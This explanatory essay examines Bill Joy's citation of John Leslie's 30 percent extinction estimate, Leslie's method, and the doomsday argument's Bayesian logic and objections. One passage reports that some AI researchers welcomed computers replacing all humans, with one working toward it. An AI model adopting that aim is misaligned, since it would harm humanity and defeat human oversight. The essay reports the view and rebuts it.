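# Bill Joy, John Leslie and the 30 percent estimate of human extinction

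## What did Bill Joy say about the odds of human extinction?

Bill Joy is an American computer scientist. He led the design of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems in 1982 and became its chief scientist in 1998, according to a profile by Dixon (2000) in *Manifest Technology*. Outside computing, people know him mainly for *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay about the end of the human race that appeared in the April issue of the magazine *Wired*. In it he reported that the philosopher John Leslie had estimated the risk of human extinction as "at least 30 percent". Joy did not mention that Leslie's estimate, which comes from a 1996 book, applies to the next five centuries.

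Joy worried that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics could copy themselves, which he argued made these technologies different from earlier dangerous ones. A bomb explodes only once, but an engineered plague or a microscopic machine could go on multiplying after its makers had lost control of it and, in the worst case, destroy the biosphere. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and large installations, whereas the newer technologies would require little more than knowledge, which a small group or a single angry person could acquire. Joy thought an intelligent robot was possible by 2030, and he expected the breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that build other things molecule by molecule, within about twenty years.

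### What a 30 percent risk can mean

A figure like Leslie's 30 percent has to be a subjective probability, a number that expresses how strongly someone believes a thing will happen. An insurer can count how many houses burn down in a year, but nobody can count extinctions that way, because there is only one humanity and it has not died out yet. Someone who gives extinction a 30 percent chance is about as confident of it as of drawing a red ball from an urn that holds three red balls and seven white ones. People can make such estimates carefully or carelessly, and they should revise them when new evidence comes in. But two well-informed people can reach quite different estimates without either making a mistake in arithmetic, and the future will not settle their disagreement, since humanity's survival would not prove a 30 percent estimate wrong.

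The number is also hard to interpret without knowing what period it covers. The risk of extinction is close to zero over the next ten minutes and, for anyone still on Earth, close to certain over the five billion years until the Sun dies. If the risk is the same in every century, 30 percent over five centuries comes to about 7 percent a century, since 0.93 to the fifth power is roughly 0.7. If the risk were instead 30 percent in each century, humanity would have only about a 17 percent chance of surviving all five.

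### The passage in Wired

Joy came to the odds after a long account of the Manhattan Project, which includes another extinction probability. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Joy wrote that a revised calculation lowered the estimated chance of destroying the world to three in a million, and the physicists went ahead with the test. (Edward Teller, whose calculation had started the worry, said that he later managed to dismiss it altogether.) Leslie's 30 percent is a hundred thousand times larger, but the comparison gives his estimate slightly too much credit, because he was judging the whole human future, while the physicists had calculated the chance of one physical process in one test.

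Joy then turned to the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has printed since 1947 to show how near it thinks the world is to catastrophe. In 2000 the clock stood at nine minutes to midnight, the Bulletin having moved it forward in 1998 after India and Pakistan joined the nuclear powers. But nobody can convert nine minutes into a percentage, and Joy treated the clock as a gauge of nuclear danger only. He asked "How high are the extinction risks?" from all the technologies together.

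Joy answered in a single sentence, using other people's estimates. One was Leslie's 30 percent, and the other came from Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose talk of people merging with robots had first made Joy worry. Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", but added that people had always accused him of being an optimist.

These figures are harder to compare than Joy's sentence suggests. Leslie's is a minimum for the risk of extinction, so the risk could be 30 percent or higher. Kurzweil's is a minimum for the chance of survival, which puts the risk anywhere below 50 percent. Someone who put the risk at 40 percent could agree with both, and Kurzweil, the optimist, may himself have put it above Leslie's minimum. Joy also didn't give a period for either estimate or explain what humanity would be making it through. Nearly all his other dates fall in the first half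 of the twenty-first century, so a reader would naturally assume the 30 percent covers that period too, which makes it far more alarming than the figure Leslie gave.

Joy added that the estimates were "not encouraging" and, correctly, that they left out many horrid outcomes short of extinction. A plague that killed nine people in ten would be the worst event in history, but it would not count towards either number. The risk of some enormous disaster must therefore be at least as high as the risk of extinction, and is probably a good deal higher.

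In a footnote to Leslie's figure, Joy named Leslie's book, *The End of the World*, and wrote that the probability is substantially higher if one accepts the physicist Brandon Carter's doomsday argument. Carter's argument is that people alive now would be surprisingly early among all humans if humanity were going to last long and grow far more numerous, which is some reason to expect that it won't. Joy also quoted Leslie's caution that the argument generates no risk estimates by itself, but is a reason to revise estimates already reached by looking at particular dangers.

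Joy had used the argument in public six months earlier, in a brief talk on October 2, 1999 at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which had just elected him a member. Because of an agreement between Joy and Wired, the Academy could not print the talk until after his essay appeared in the magazine. The text, Joy's *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000), contains no percentage. Joy reasoned from cosmology that intelligent life is probably rare, because humans appeared around the middle of the Earth's expected lifetime, and if intelligent life were very common, it would most likely have appeared much sooner. He said its rarity alone is reason to treat intelligent life as precious. He added that the doomsday argument, "while controversial", supported "the suspicion that we live at a uniquely dangerous time".

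"Suspicion" seems about as strong a word as the doomsday argument could justify. By April, Joy had moved the argument to a footnote, keeping the "if" but dropping "controversial", and had put a percentage in the main text.

### From the odds to relinquishment

Joy used the figures as a hinge. "Faced with such assessments", he wrote, some serious people already wanted to leave Earth as quickly as possible and colonize the galaxy with von Neumann probes, spacecraft that copy themselves as they travel from star to star. On Kurzweil's and the roboticist Hans Moravec's predictions, Joy remarked, the move might be necessary by the middle of the century. He had two objections. Most people would stay behind, and somebody would have to answer for their fate. And the colonists would probably take their problems with them, or find later that the problems had followed. (He might have added that a von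 Neumann probe is itself a self-replicating machine.)

Joy also rejected technological shields. He recalled the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's planned defence against Soviet missiles, and quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who had called such a national umbrella nonsense. Eric Drexler, whose *Engines of Creation* had introduced Joy to nanotechnology, had proposed a nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy replied that immune systems sometimes attack the body they protect, and that nothing could prevent this one from attacking the biosphere. He thought shields against robots and engineered organisms were equally hopeless in the time available, and that even if people could build them, the side effects would be at least as dangerous as the original threat.

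The remaining option was relinquishment, by which Joy meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by agreeing not to seek some of the knowledge behind them. His model was the unilateral American decision to give up biological weapons, which was followed by the 1972 treaty on biological weapons and the 1993 treaty on chemical weapons. He admitted that commercial technologies would be much harder to police. Inspectors would need access to companies as well as government laboratories, which would weaken protections for privacy and trade secrets. Scientists would need an ethical code like the Hippocratic oath and the courage to report one another.

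Joy's argument depends less on the 30 percent than its position in the essay suggests. His objections to colonies and shields would be equally strong or weak if the risk were 3 percent. Earlier in the essay, he asks whether people should not proceed with great caution if extinction is "a likely, or even possible, outcome" of technology, and even a very small risk would meet that condition. The percentage matters more when he asks people to give something up. Near the end, he questions whether anyone needs to take "such a high risk of total destruction" to gain more knowledge and more things. Calling the risk "high" requires some estimate of it, and his only numbers for the present danger came from Leslie and Kurzweil.

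### Did Joy think 30 percent too low?

Joy did not call Leslie's estimate too low, although he does in some retellings. The confusion probably starts with a remark about Kurzweil near the beginning of the essay. After reading part of Kurzweil's forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Joy felt sure that Kurzweil was "understating the probability of a bad outcome along this path". Joy was criticizing Kurzweil there, not Leslie, and referring to bad outcomes in general. Readers who combine this remark with his later comment about disasters short of extinction, and with the "substantially higher" of the footnote, might conclude that he had raised the number. The footnote comes closest to supporting the claim, but in it Joy was reporting what follows if one accepts Carter's argument, and he did not say whether he accepted it.

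The missing statement does not appear in his interviews either. Two days before the essay went online, Joel Garreau of the Washington Post reported that Joy had suggested the new technologies could cause "something like extinction" within two generations. *Are we awake yet?* (Atlee, 2000) reprinted the article. Joy told Garreau that the risk was "very high" if nobody acted, but he meant the risk "of one crazy person doing something very bad", which could still leave most of humanity alive.

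The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* records that in April 2000 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter brought Joy, Kurzweil and Moravec together at Stanford University to discuss whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. Soon afterwards, in the Salon interview *Killjoy*, Joy made his most direct comment on forecasting. He said that people can recognize a situation of great danger, but that "to predict anything with specificity is extremely difficult" because so many fields are advancing in parallel. If he believed this, he had little reason to raise Leslie's estimate from 30 percent to 40 or 50.

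Joy had not settled on where the danger lay. He told Salon that commercial companies did not worry him but "crazy people" did. In *An Interview with Bill Joy*, with Walker that same year, he said he was less concerned about a James Bond villain than about a normal business venture with a disastrous result that nobody had foreseen. An estimate of the total risk would have to include both dangers, and Joy did not estimate either.

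According to Dixon's count, by October 2000 Joy was producing at least one follow-up article or talk a week, so he could have mentioned Leslie in one of them. But the claim that he thought 30 percent was too low goes beyond what he wrote in the essay, and nobody should attribute it to him without a quotation.

Wired interviewed Joy three years later, just after he had left Sun. "I stand by everything I wrote," he told Reiss (2003) in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, though he pointed out that the magazine had chosen the original article's title. He again gave no probability of extinction. He had written two manuscripts of a book on the subject but was holding off because he was not satisfied with his own prescriptions.

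### What he said later

From 2004 Joy talked more about catastrophes that people would survive. That June he told the New York Times he was worried about a "civilization changing event", according to the blog post *Bill Joy on Civilization-changing Events* (2004). At a conference the following month, he said he expected a crisis that would draw attention away from terror and war, according to Ito's *Brainstorm 2004 notes* (2004). He suggested a pandemic, an irreversible change in the climate or the overconsumption of something like oil, and named a possible benefit of each. A pandemic, for instance, might leave people with more respect for natural systems. People would have to survive these crises to benefit from them, so Joy cannot have had extinction in mind.

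Joy had given up the book by the time of his 2006 TED talk, *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about* (Joy, 2006). He described his investments in education, green materials and defence against pandemics, then conceded that more technology would not solve the problem he had raised in Wired. He said society would have to limit individuals' access to "pandemic power". He also wanted to make businesses insure themselves against the catastrophes they might cause, so that a company with a new drug would have to convince an actuary that it was safe. This is a curious proposal from someone who had found specific prediction so difficult. An actuary would have to put a number on the danger, and for a disaster that has never happened, that number would be a subjective probability much like Leslie's.

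Huang (2006) interviewed Joy at the same conference for New Scientist, in *How much do we need to know?*, and asked him whether the human race would survive the next hundred years. Joy replied that people would have to go through a pandemic to understand that sort of threat, and that he was not sure they would do so before someone unleashed the technology. He then said, "Either way, I don't believe we will become extinct this century", though he did think that people could make "a pretty big mess".

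Here Joy finally gives his own answer about extinction, with a time horizon. It is less of a retreat than it sounds, because someone who puts the chance of extinction this century at 7 percent, or even 30, can truthfully say that he does not believe it will happen. Joy's emphasis had changed, however. In 2000 he wrote that humans might be replaced or wiped out by their own inventions, and by 2006 he was mostly talking about influenza. The blog post *Bill Joy At TED* describes him after 2006 as "something of a cautiously optimistic agnostic". That seems fair on extinction but too optimistic on everything else, given what he had just told the TED audience about the limits of technical fixes.

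In an oral history for the Computer History Museum (2011), recorded three weeks into the Fukushima nuclear accident, Joy said that the issues in his essay "still bear down on us", though climate change had become almost more pressing for him. He also said that some thousand-year event happens every few years. For example, if there are 300 separate kinds of disaster, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of striking in a given year, one will strike about every three years. This is a good reason to prepare for rare disasters, but Joy did not use it to estimate the odds of extinction.

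The journalist Steven Levy asked Joy in 2017 whether artificial intelligence threatens humanity. The blog post *The City Becomes A Simulation Of Itself* reproduces his reply. Joy said he had written about that a long time ago, and now thought genetic technology was the really dangerous kind of nanotechnology because it is compatible with human biology and can be contagious. He also saw "ethical risks and danger in AI", but gave no odds for either. In 2000 he had called relinquishment the only realistic alternative. He now told Levy, "I don't know how to slow the thing down," and said he had decided to spend his time on clean technology instead.

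## How did John Leslie arrive at 30 percent?

John Leslie was a philosopher at the University of Guelph, in Ontario, who had written a good deal about cosmology and ethics. In *The End of the World* (1996) he went through the ways humanity might die out and then gave his impression of the overall odds, without calculating them. Ronald Bracewell, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford University, quoted Leslie's estimate in his review of the book, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (Times Higher Education, 1996). Leslie felt "inclined to say" that humanity's chance of avoiding extinction for the next five centuries was "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which leaves the 30 percent chance of extinction that Joy cited.

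### The dangers on Leslie's list

Bracewell copied out Leslie's list, which has 27 entries. Seven are risks that people already recognised in 1996: nuclear, biological and chemical warfare, destruction of the ozone layer, the greenhouse effect, pollution and disease. Leslie thought people often overlooked another sixteen. Seven of these are natural disasters, such as volcanic eruptions, asteroids and nearby supernovas. The other nine are listed as man-made, though they include annihilation by extraterrestrials as well as genetic engineering, nanotechnology, computers and the creation of a new big bang in a laboratory. Both groups end with "Something-we-know-not-what". The last four entries are risks from philosophy and religion, including Schopenhauer's pessimism.

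Leslie was serious about the philosophical risks. A month before the book came out, he summarised it in a Times Higher Education article, *The end is nigh* (1996). There he complained that many philosophers saw nothing tragic in the extinction of all intelligent life. In their view, people who will never exist cannot have a right to be born. Leslie thought such doctrines were one more threat to survival, "assuming that anyone listened to philosophers".

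Some entries on Leslie's list involve no catastrophe. One is an unwillingness to rear children. Reilly (1998), in *The Long View*, reports Leslie's calculation that the human race would die out by 2400 if everyone had Germany's birth rate. That is well within five centuries, but it assumes that people would not start having more children as the population shrank.

For most of the dangers, Leslie described a mechanism and explained why the usual reassurances might fail. On the greenhouse effect, he wrote that warming could release methane from the land and the continental shelves. Molecule for molecule, methane is about 30 times as powerful a greenhouse gas as carbon dioxide, so its release would cause more warming, which would release more methane. On disease, he recalled that when the rabbit virus myxomatosis first reached Australia, it killed all but two in every 1,000 infected rabbits,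 and he asked whether something similar might soon hit humans. But if a plague that deadly had infected everyone alive in 1996, more than eleven million people would still have survived, so extinction would have required another disaster as well.

Leslie's comments on computers and nanotechnology are the most relevant to Joy, who worried about both. Leslie considered computers the main threat in the near future. They already controlled nuclear weapons, to a degree that governments kept secret, and ran information systems that might break down catastrophically. He also said that people working on artificial intelligence often expected computers to overtake humans during the coming century. Several of them thought it might then be good for computers to replace everybody, since computers could be happier, smarter and longer-lived. At least one expert had announced that he was working towards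 this. Leslie replied that it was far from clear that computers, however smart, would ever be conscious and so have lives worth living.

The nanotechnology danger Leslie had in mind was "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves until they have crowded out everything else. He thought it was probably another two or three centuries away. Four years later, Joy expected the breakthrough to molecular assemblers within about twenty years. So whatever risk nanotechnology added to Leslie's total, he expected nearly all of it to come long after the period Joy was writing about.

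Reviews of the survey were mixed. In Quill and Quire's 1996 review of *The End of the World*, John Allemang found the information detailed and up to date, citing the false alarms in military detection systems as an example. Reilly complained that Leslie had piled up the scenarios "without much attention to order or plausibility". He was most intrigued by the idea that a physics experiment might upset the state of empty space and so end the universe, but he thought that danger was pretty clearly imaginary.

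A larger problem is that the descriptions are much gloomier than the total. Bracewell, after so many assessments of high risk, called the 70 percent "a relief". Leslie wrote, for example, that numerous climatologists saw "a large chance of a greenhouse runaway" if the world failed to cut its emissions, and that greenhouse warming could be fatal. Anyone who accepted this and doubted that the world would make the cuts would put the risk from the greenhouse effect alone well above 5 percent. Yet 5 percent was Leslie's first estimate for all the dangers together. He may have expected the cuts to happen, or expected some people to survive the heat, but the article gives no percentage for any single danger, so readers cannot check how he got from the descriptions to the number.

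### From Leslie's sentence to Joy's

Joy's arithmetic was correct, since a chance of survival of at most 70 percent means a risk of extinction of at least 30 percent. But Leslie hedged the figure twice, with "inclined to say" and "perhaps", and Joy turned it into a firm minimum. Leslie also called a 70 percent chance of survival "encouragingly high", while Joy called the estimates he had collected "not encouraging". Both reactions are reasonable, because whether 70 percent is a good chance depends on the stakes.

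Leaving out the five centuries was more misleading. Spread evenly, Leslie's 30 percent comes to about 6.9 percent a century (1 − 0.7^(1/5)), the figure Aird (2020) also gives in a database of such estimates. Over fifty years, roughly the period that most of Joy's predictions cover, the risk would be about 3.5 percent. A reader who assumed that the 30 percent applied to those fifty years would overstate Leslie's estimate more than eightfold.

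The constant rate simplifies the calculation, but Leslie probably did not believe in it. He expected trouble from computers soon and from grey goo much later. If he thought the next hundred years were the most dangerous, more than 6.9 of the 30 percentage points fall in that century. Joy could have argued that most of the risk comes early, but he would have needed his own argument, because Leslie gave one number for the whole period.

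Joy also used the figure as the risk of extinction from technology, and above all from genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Leslie's total is broader, and includes supernovas, volcanoes, falling birth rates and pessimistic philosophy such as Schopenhauer's. The natural disasters probably add little, as humanity has survived them for tens of thousands of years. But nuclear war and damage to the atmosphere may account for a large share, and neither depends on the new technologies that Joy wanted people to give up.

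### Does the 30 percent already include the doomsday argument?

Leslie gave two other figures in his article. He was at first inclined to put the risk of "Doom Within Five Centuries" at only about 5 percent, which he called a "guesstimate", though not one "pulled out of thin air". He raised this to 40 percent after taking account of Carter's doomsday argument, giving humans "little more than a half chance" of surviving the next 500 years.

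These numbers are hard to reconcile with Joy's footnote. Joy wrote that the probability is substantially higher than 30 percent if one accepts the doomsday argument, which implies that 30 percent is the estimate before the argument is applied. In the article, the estimate before the argument is 5 percent, and a number close to Joy's appears only afterwards. The difference matters to people who reject the argument, as many philosophers do. They could still accept Leslie's 30 percent if Joy was right, but if that figure already includes the argument, they should use something like 5 percent over five centuries, or about 1 percent a century.

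The layout of the book gives Joy some support. In *The End of the World*, the chapter called "Judging the Risks" comes third, and the two chapters on the doomsday argument come fifth and sixth. Joy's footnote cites page 145 of some 310, which is probably too early for those two chapters. Leslie may therefore have judged the risks in the ordinary way, arrived at 30 percent, and only then brought in Carter's argument. But Joy also cites pages 1 and 3, apparently for the passages he quotes about the argument, so Leslie seems to have introduced it at the start and could easily have had it in mind by page 145.

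The arithmetic suggests that 30 percent was not Leslie's estimate before he applied the doomsday argument. The argument raises an estimate that someone already has, as even *Apocalypse not just now*, a hostile review in the London Review of Books, explains. An argument strong enough to raise 5 percent to 40 would raise 30 percent to about 84, and nobody who put the risk that high would have called humanity's prospects encouraging. Leslie might have applied the argument less forcefully in the book than in the article, but he would have had to weaken it a great deal to stay near 30 percent.

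His later papers help a little. In the abstract of *Risking human extinction* (1999), Leslie listed much the same dangers and concluded that, "despite Carter's disturbing argument", humanity's prospects of lasting another five hundred years may well be good. He had clearly taken the argument into account, and he sounded much as he had when he gave the 70 percent. He also mentioned that the argument is weaker if the future is not yet fixed, which may be why he could accept it and stay fairly cheerful. In the gloomier abstract of *The risk that humans will soon be extinct* (2010), he judged that humanity's chances of colonizing the galaxy "cannot be high". But colonizing the galaxy is much harder than lasting until 2500, and he gave no percentage for either.

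Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) write in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* that Leslie used the doomsday argument to help form his prior, the probability he started from before he looked at the evidence about particular dangers. In the article, however, he started with the dangers and then used the argument to revise his estimate. On either account, the final estimate includes the argument.

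So the 30 percent probably does include the argument, in which case Joy counts it twice in his footnote. This is not certain, because the sentence Bracewell quotes fits both readings and neither later abstract refers back to the 70 percent. The article does not settle the question either, since someone who puts the risk at 40 percent can also say that the chance of survival is "perhaps as high as" 70 percent.

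### Could Leslie have calculated the total?

Bracewell thought Leslie should have combined the separate probabilities. He objected that, after so much discussion of risk assessment, Leslie had told readers merely what he felt inclined to say. Leslie's stated reason for not combining them was that the "estimated total risk of Doom Soon", his name for early extinction, "cannot possibly exceed 100 per cent". Bracewell answered that actuaries deal with this problem all the time. A person may die of many causes, each with its own probability at each age, and an actuary can still calculate the combined chance of death for each year and use it to work out life expectancy.

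Leslie's reason is a good one for not adding the risks up. If each of his 27 entries carried a 5 percent risk, the sum would be an impossible 135 percent. But the standard method is to multiply the chances of survival. Suppose, to take an invented example, that humanity faces seven independent dangers over the next five centuries, each with a 5 percent chance of causing extinction. The chance of escaping any one of them is 0.95, and the chance of escaping all seven is 0.95^7, or about 0.70, so the total risk is about 30 percent. Addition would give 35 percent, because it counts more than once the futures in which two or more of the dangers would have been fatal. Multiplication can never take the total past 100 percent. Even with all 27 entries at 5 percent, the total is about 75 percent.

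The same approach can be used to calculate humanity's life expectancy. If extinction has a 30 percent chance of happening within five centuries and the rate never changes, the average survival time is about 1,400 years. With Leslie's first estimate of 5 percent, the average is nearly 10,000 years.

Bracewell was right that Leslie could have done this, and Leslie would have had to give a number for each danger, which other people could then have disputed separately. But the total would not have been much more reliable, because the multiplication assumes that the dangers are independent, and Leslie's are not. A nuclear war might release engineered germs, and an environmental collapse might start the war. If the seven dangers in the example could only strike together, the total risk would be 5 percent, and if no two of them could occur in the same future, it would be 35 percent. For such cases,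 Beard and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects in which the analyst states how probable each event is, given the events that lead to it. But they warn that when evidence is sparse, the result can depend heavily on the probabilities the analyst starts with.

There is very little evidence about the risk of human extinction, and Leslie had no equivalent of an actuary's records of millions of deaths. If each of the seven invented risks were 2 percent instead of 5, the total would fall to 13 percent, and if each were 10 percent, it would rise to 52. With all 27 entries on Leslie's list, even smaller differences matter. If the dangers are independent and equally likely, a total of 5 percent requires a risk of about 0.2 percent from each, and a total of 30 percent requires about 1.3 percent. It would be hard to justify choosing either 0.2 or 1.3 percent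 over the other for a big bang in a laboratory, and harder still for something-we-know-not-what.

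## How does the doomsday argument raise the estimate, and is it sound?

Brandon Carter came up with the doomsday argument in the early 1980s but left most of his lectures on it unpublished. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Doomsday Argument* (2002), Leslie heard rumours of it from another physicist, Frank Tipler, and in 1989 was the first to set it out clearly in print. The astrophysicist Richard Gott published an independent version in 1993, which uses the number of people born so far to estimate how many are still to come, without considering any particular danger.

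### From numbered balls to birth ranks

Suppose an urn contains either 10 or 100 balls, numbered from 1 upwards. You draw one at random, and it is number 3. The chance of drawing number 3 is 1 in 10 if the urn holds 10 balls and 1 in 100 if it holds 100. Because the draw is ten times as likely with 10 balls, it should make you more confident that the urn holds 10.

Leslie liked to say that people alive now would be "exceptionally early" if humanity had a long future, as if drawing number 3 favoured the smaller urn because 3 is near the start of 100. Mark Greenberg, who wrote the hostile review in the London Review of Books, pointed out that earliness is irrelevant. If an urn contains either 20 or 40 names and yours comes out 20th, the smaller number becomes more probable even though 20th is in the middle of 40, because any given place is twice as probable when there are half as many places.

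In the doomsday argument, people replace the balls. Your birth rank, your place in the order of all human births, is about 50 billion. Suppose there are two hypotheses about how many humans will ever live: 100 billion (Doom Soon) or 10 trillion (Doom Delayed). If you can treat yourself as a random draw from all of them, your chance of having your exact birth rank is 1 in 100 billion on Doom Soon and 1 in 10 trillion on Doom Delayed. The first chance is 100 times the second, so the likelihood ratio is 100 in favor of Doom Soon.

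Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest when written in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A prior of 5 percent for Doom Soon means odds of 5 to 95. Multiplying these odds by 100 gives 500 to 95, which is a probability of 500/(500 + 95), or about 84 percent. On this argument, a person who thought early extinction unlikely should now think it likely.

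These totals fit Leslie's time horizon fairly well. At about 130 million births a year, roughly the rate in the 1990s, the total would reach around 115 billion in another five centuries, but it would take more than 75,000 years to reach 10 trillion. The calculation is based on the number of people rather than the number of years, however. As Bostrom notes, a much smaller population could last a very long time without making us unusually early in the order of human births, so someone could accept the argument and expect humanity to shrink instead of dying out.

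The formula bears out Leslie's caution that the argument produces no estimates by itself, since the likelihood ratio needs a prior to multiply. Here is what happens to four different priors, with the ratio of 100 from the example and with a smaller ratio of 12.7:

| Prior for Doom Soon | Posterior, ratio 12.7 | Posterior, ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.3% | 9% |
| 1% | 11% | 50% |
| 5% | 40% | 84% |
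| 30% | 84% | 98% |

Someone who starts with a prior of 0.1 percent can accept the argument at the higher ratio and still think humanity will probably survive. Any mistake in the prior carries over into the final estimate.

### Why Leslie stopped at 40 percent

Leslie's percentages imply the smaller ratio in the table. He went from 5 percent to 40 percent, or from odds of 5 to 95 to odds of 40 to 60, which requires a likelihood ratio of about 12.7.

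Leslie's description of our place in history would justify a far larger increase. He wrote in his 1996 article that roughly one in ten of all the humans born so far is alive today. If humanity lasted for many more centuries, or colonised the galaxy, the share living at our time might fall to one in 10,000, or even below one in ten million. One in 10,000 is smaller than one in ten by a factor of 1,000, which is enough to raise an estimate of 5 percent to 98 percent. For one in ten million, the factor is a million, which would make extinction almost certain. Leslie evidently did not apply the argument at close to full strength.

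The likely reason is the qualification in *Risking human extinction*, where Leslie called the world probably indeterministic, meaning that its present state does not determine everything that will happen. Nine years later, *Infinitely long afterlives and the doomsday argument* (Leslie 2008) went a little further, suggesting that the argument may not support a strongly pessimistic conclusion in an indeterministic world.

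The urn example illustrates this too. In the original version, all the balls are in the urn before you draw. Suppose instead that the urn holds ten balls, you draw number 3, and then somebody tosses a coin to decide whether to add another ninety. You were drawing from ten balls however the coin landed, so you can't learn anything about the toss from your number. If humanity's survival depends on events that are still undetermined, as the toss was when you drew, there is not yet a fixed total number of humans to sample from. Leslie presumably thought that some of the future is undetermined and some is already settled, such as the path of a comet on a collision course, which would weaken the argument without destroying it.

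Bostrom does not accept that indeterminism makes this difference. But *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, by the physicist Ken Olum (2000), adapts an example from Bostrom's own work that shows why someone might want Leslie's qualification. Astronomers find that a nearby star has a 90 percent chance of exploding, which would do great damage on Earth without killing everybody. People make a firm plan to colonise space if the star explodes, and not otherwise. An explosion would then lead to a vast human population, and everyone alive today would be extraordinarily early in human history. If colonisation would multiply the human total by 100, doomsday reasoning implies that making the plan cuts the risk of an explosion from 90 percent to about 8 percent.

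That is absurd, and Leslie can avoid only some of the absurdity by saying that the explosion is not yet determined. Olum points out that the same reasoning applies to a star that has already exploded, or failed to, but whose light has not reached us. The plan still appears to change the odds, even though the outcome is already fixed.

### Greenberg's two objections

Greenberg's two main objections concern differences between people and balls. The first is that nobody drew us at random. Drawing ball 3 favours the ten-ball urn only if every ball in each urn had an equal chance of selection. If balls 11 to 100 were heavier and always sank out of reach, number 3 would come up just as often from either urn, and drawing it would be no evidence for either. We have taken the person closest to hand rather than picking someone at random from everyone who will ever live, which we have no way of doing.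 Greenberg compares this to choosing a random square foot of England and taking the nearest person, who would usually live in the countryside, although most English people live in towns.

Leslie answered that no actual lottery is necessary. He thought people should regard their own position as fairly typical unless they have evidence to the contrary. He argued that if every human who ever lives bets on being in a typical position, more will win than lose. Bostrom turned the idea into the self-sampling assumption, the rule that you should reason as if you were chosen at random from all the observers who ever exist.

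Bostrom (2001) replied to Greenberg in *A Critical Look at Mark Greenberg's attempted refutation of the Doomsday argument* that the "as if" in the rule concerns how confident a person should be, not a physical process that gives people their places in history. He asks you to imagine that amnesia has made you forget your birth rank. A reliable person tells you that the total number of humans will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and you have no reason to think you are any particular one of them. If you then learn that you are number 60 billion, you should become much more confident of the smaller total. Someone who never had amnesia has the same information, so they should be equally confident of the smaller total.

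This clever reply answers Greenberg's complaint that nobody held a draw, but it is less successful as a positive case for the doomsday argument. The story needs a person who knows everything relevant about the dangers facing humanity but has no idea of her birth rank, and in his own chapter Bostrom was not sure that anyone could describe such a person coherently. Someone who knows enough about nuclear weapons and nanotechnology to estimate the risk will usually know roughly what century it is, which gives her some idea of her birth rank.

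Greenberg's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that drawing ball 3 favours the smaller urn only if ball 3 would have been in the urn on either hypothesis. If the ten-ball urn contains ten numbers chosen at random from 1 to 100, the chance that ball 3 is in it is 1 in 10, and the chance of then drawing it is also 1 in 10. The overall chance is 1 in 100, the same as for the hundred-ball urn, so drawing ball 3 doesn't favour either urn.

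For people, this creates a dilemma. If you could have had any birth rank, then on Doom Delayed you would most likely have come after the first 100 billion people, and you can't assume that you would have existed if humanity had stopped there. If the first 100 billion would have been the same people whatever happened later, then your birth rank was fixed, so it is equally probable on both hypotheses and the likelihood ratio is 1.

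Leslie replied that the only relevant probability is your chance of finding yourself in the twentieth century, given that you were born human. When Greenberg pressed him in a public exchange, Leslie said that we need to consider only the actual course of history, in which you certainly exist. He also thought it offended intuition to say that anyone's chance of being born rises with the number of humans.

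Greenberg's argument is stronger than Leslie's here. A likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is on two possible histories, so someone who considers only the actual one has nothing to compare. Bostrom defends Leslie more carefully. He argues that you should treat yourself as a random member of the people who actually exist, whoever they turn out to be, because merely possible people never wonder about their birth ranks. This is consistent, but it requires you not to treat your own existence as evidence about how many people there are, and many philosophers and physicists think it is evidence.

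### Does your existence cancel the shift?

One objection to the doomsday argument relies on the self-indication assumption, under which your own existence favours hypotheses with more observers, because more people means more chances for one of them to be you. Dennis Dieks used something like it against the argument in 1992, and Kopf, Krtous and Page (1994) first showed that it exactly cancels the argument's shift towards early extinction, according to the history in Bostrom's *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* (2002).

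In the worked example, the prior odds for Doom Soon were 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Before considering your birth rank, you weight each hypothesis by the number of people who would ever live if it were true, 100 billion against 10 trillion. That divides the odds for Doom Soon by 100, to 1 to 1,900, a probability of about 0.05 percent. Taking your birth rank into account then multiplies the odds by 100, which returns the probability to the original 5 percent. The two adjustments cancel whatever the numbers are, because a hypothesis with N people gains a factor of N from your existence and loses the same factor from your birth rank. On this view, Leslie should not have raised his first estimate.

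Olum's case for the assumption uses two versions of an experiment. In both, a fair coin decides whether ten people or a thousand go into numbered rooms. In the random version, the experimenter picks the subjects from a huge pool. If you find yourself in a room, you should be 99 percent sure that she needed a thousand people, since you probably would not have been picked for a group of ten. If you then learn that your room is among the first ten, the odds return to even. In the guaranteed version, she has promised you a place whichever way the coin lands. Being in a room is then no evidence about the coin, and a room number of ten or lower should make you 99 percent sure that there are only ten people. The doomsday argument works if human life resembles the guaranteed version. Olum thinks it can't, because at most ten people could have had such a promise, and there is no reason to suppose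 that you were guaranteed a place in the universe when billions of others were not.

The assumption also supports conclusions that make this less persuasive. Bostrom's example is the "presumptuous philosopher". Physicists have narrowed the possible theories of the universe down to two equally plausible ones. One implies that there are a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because our existence already makes the theory with more observers a trillion times more probable. Bostrom doubts that this reasoning could settle the question. He adds that anyone who applies the assumption consistently has to be certain that the universe is infinite, without observing it.

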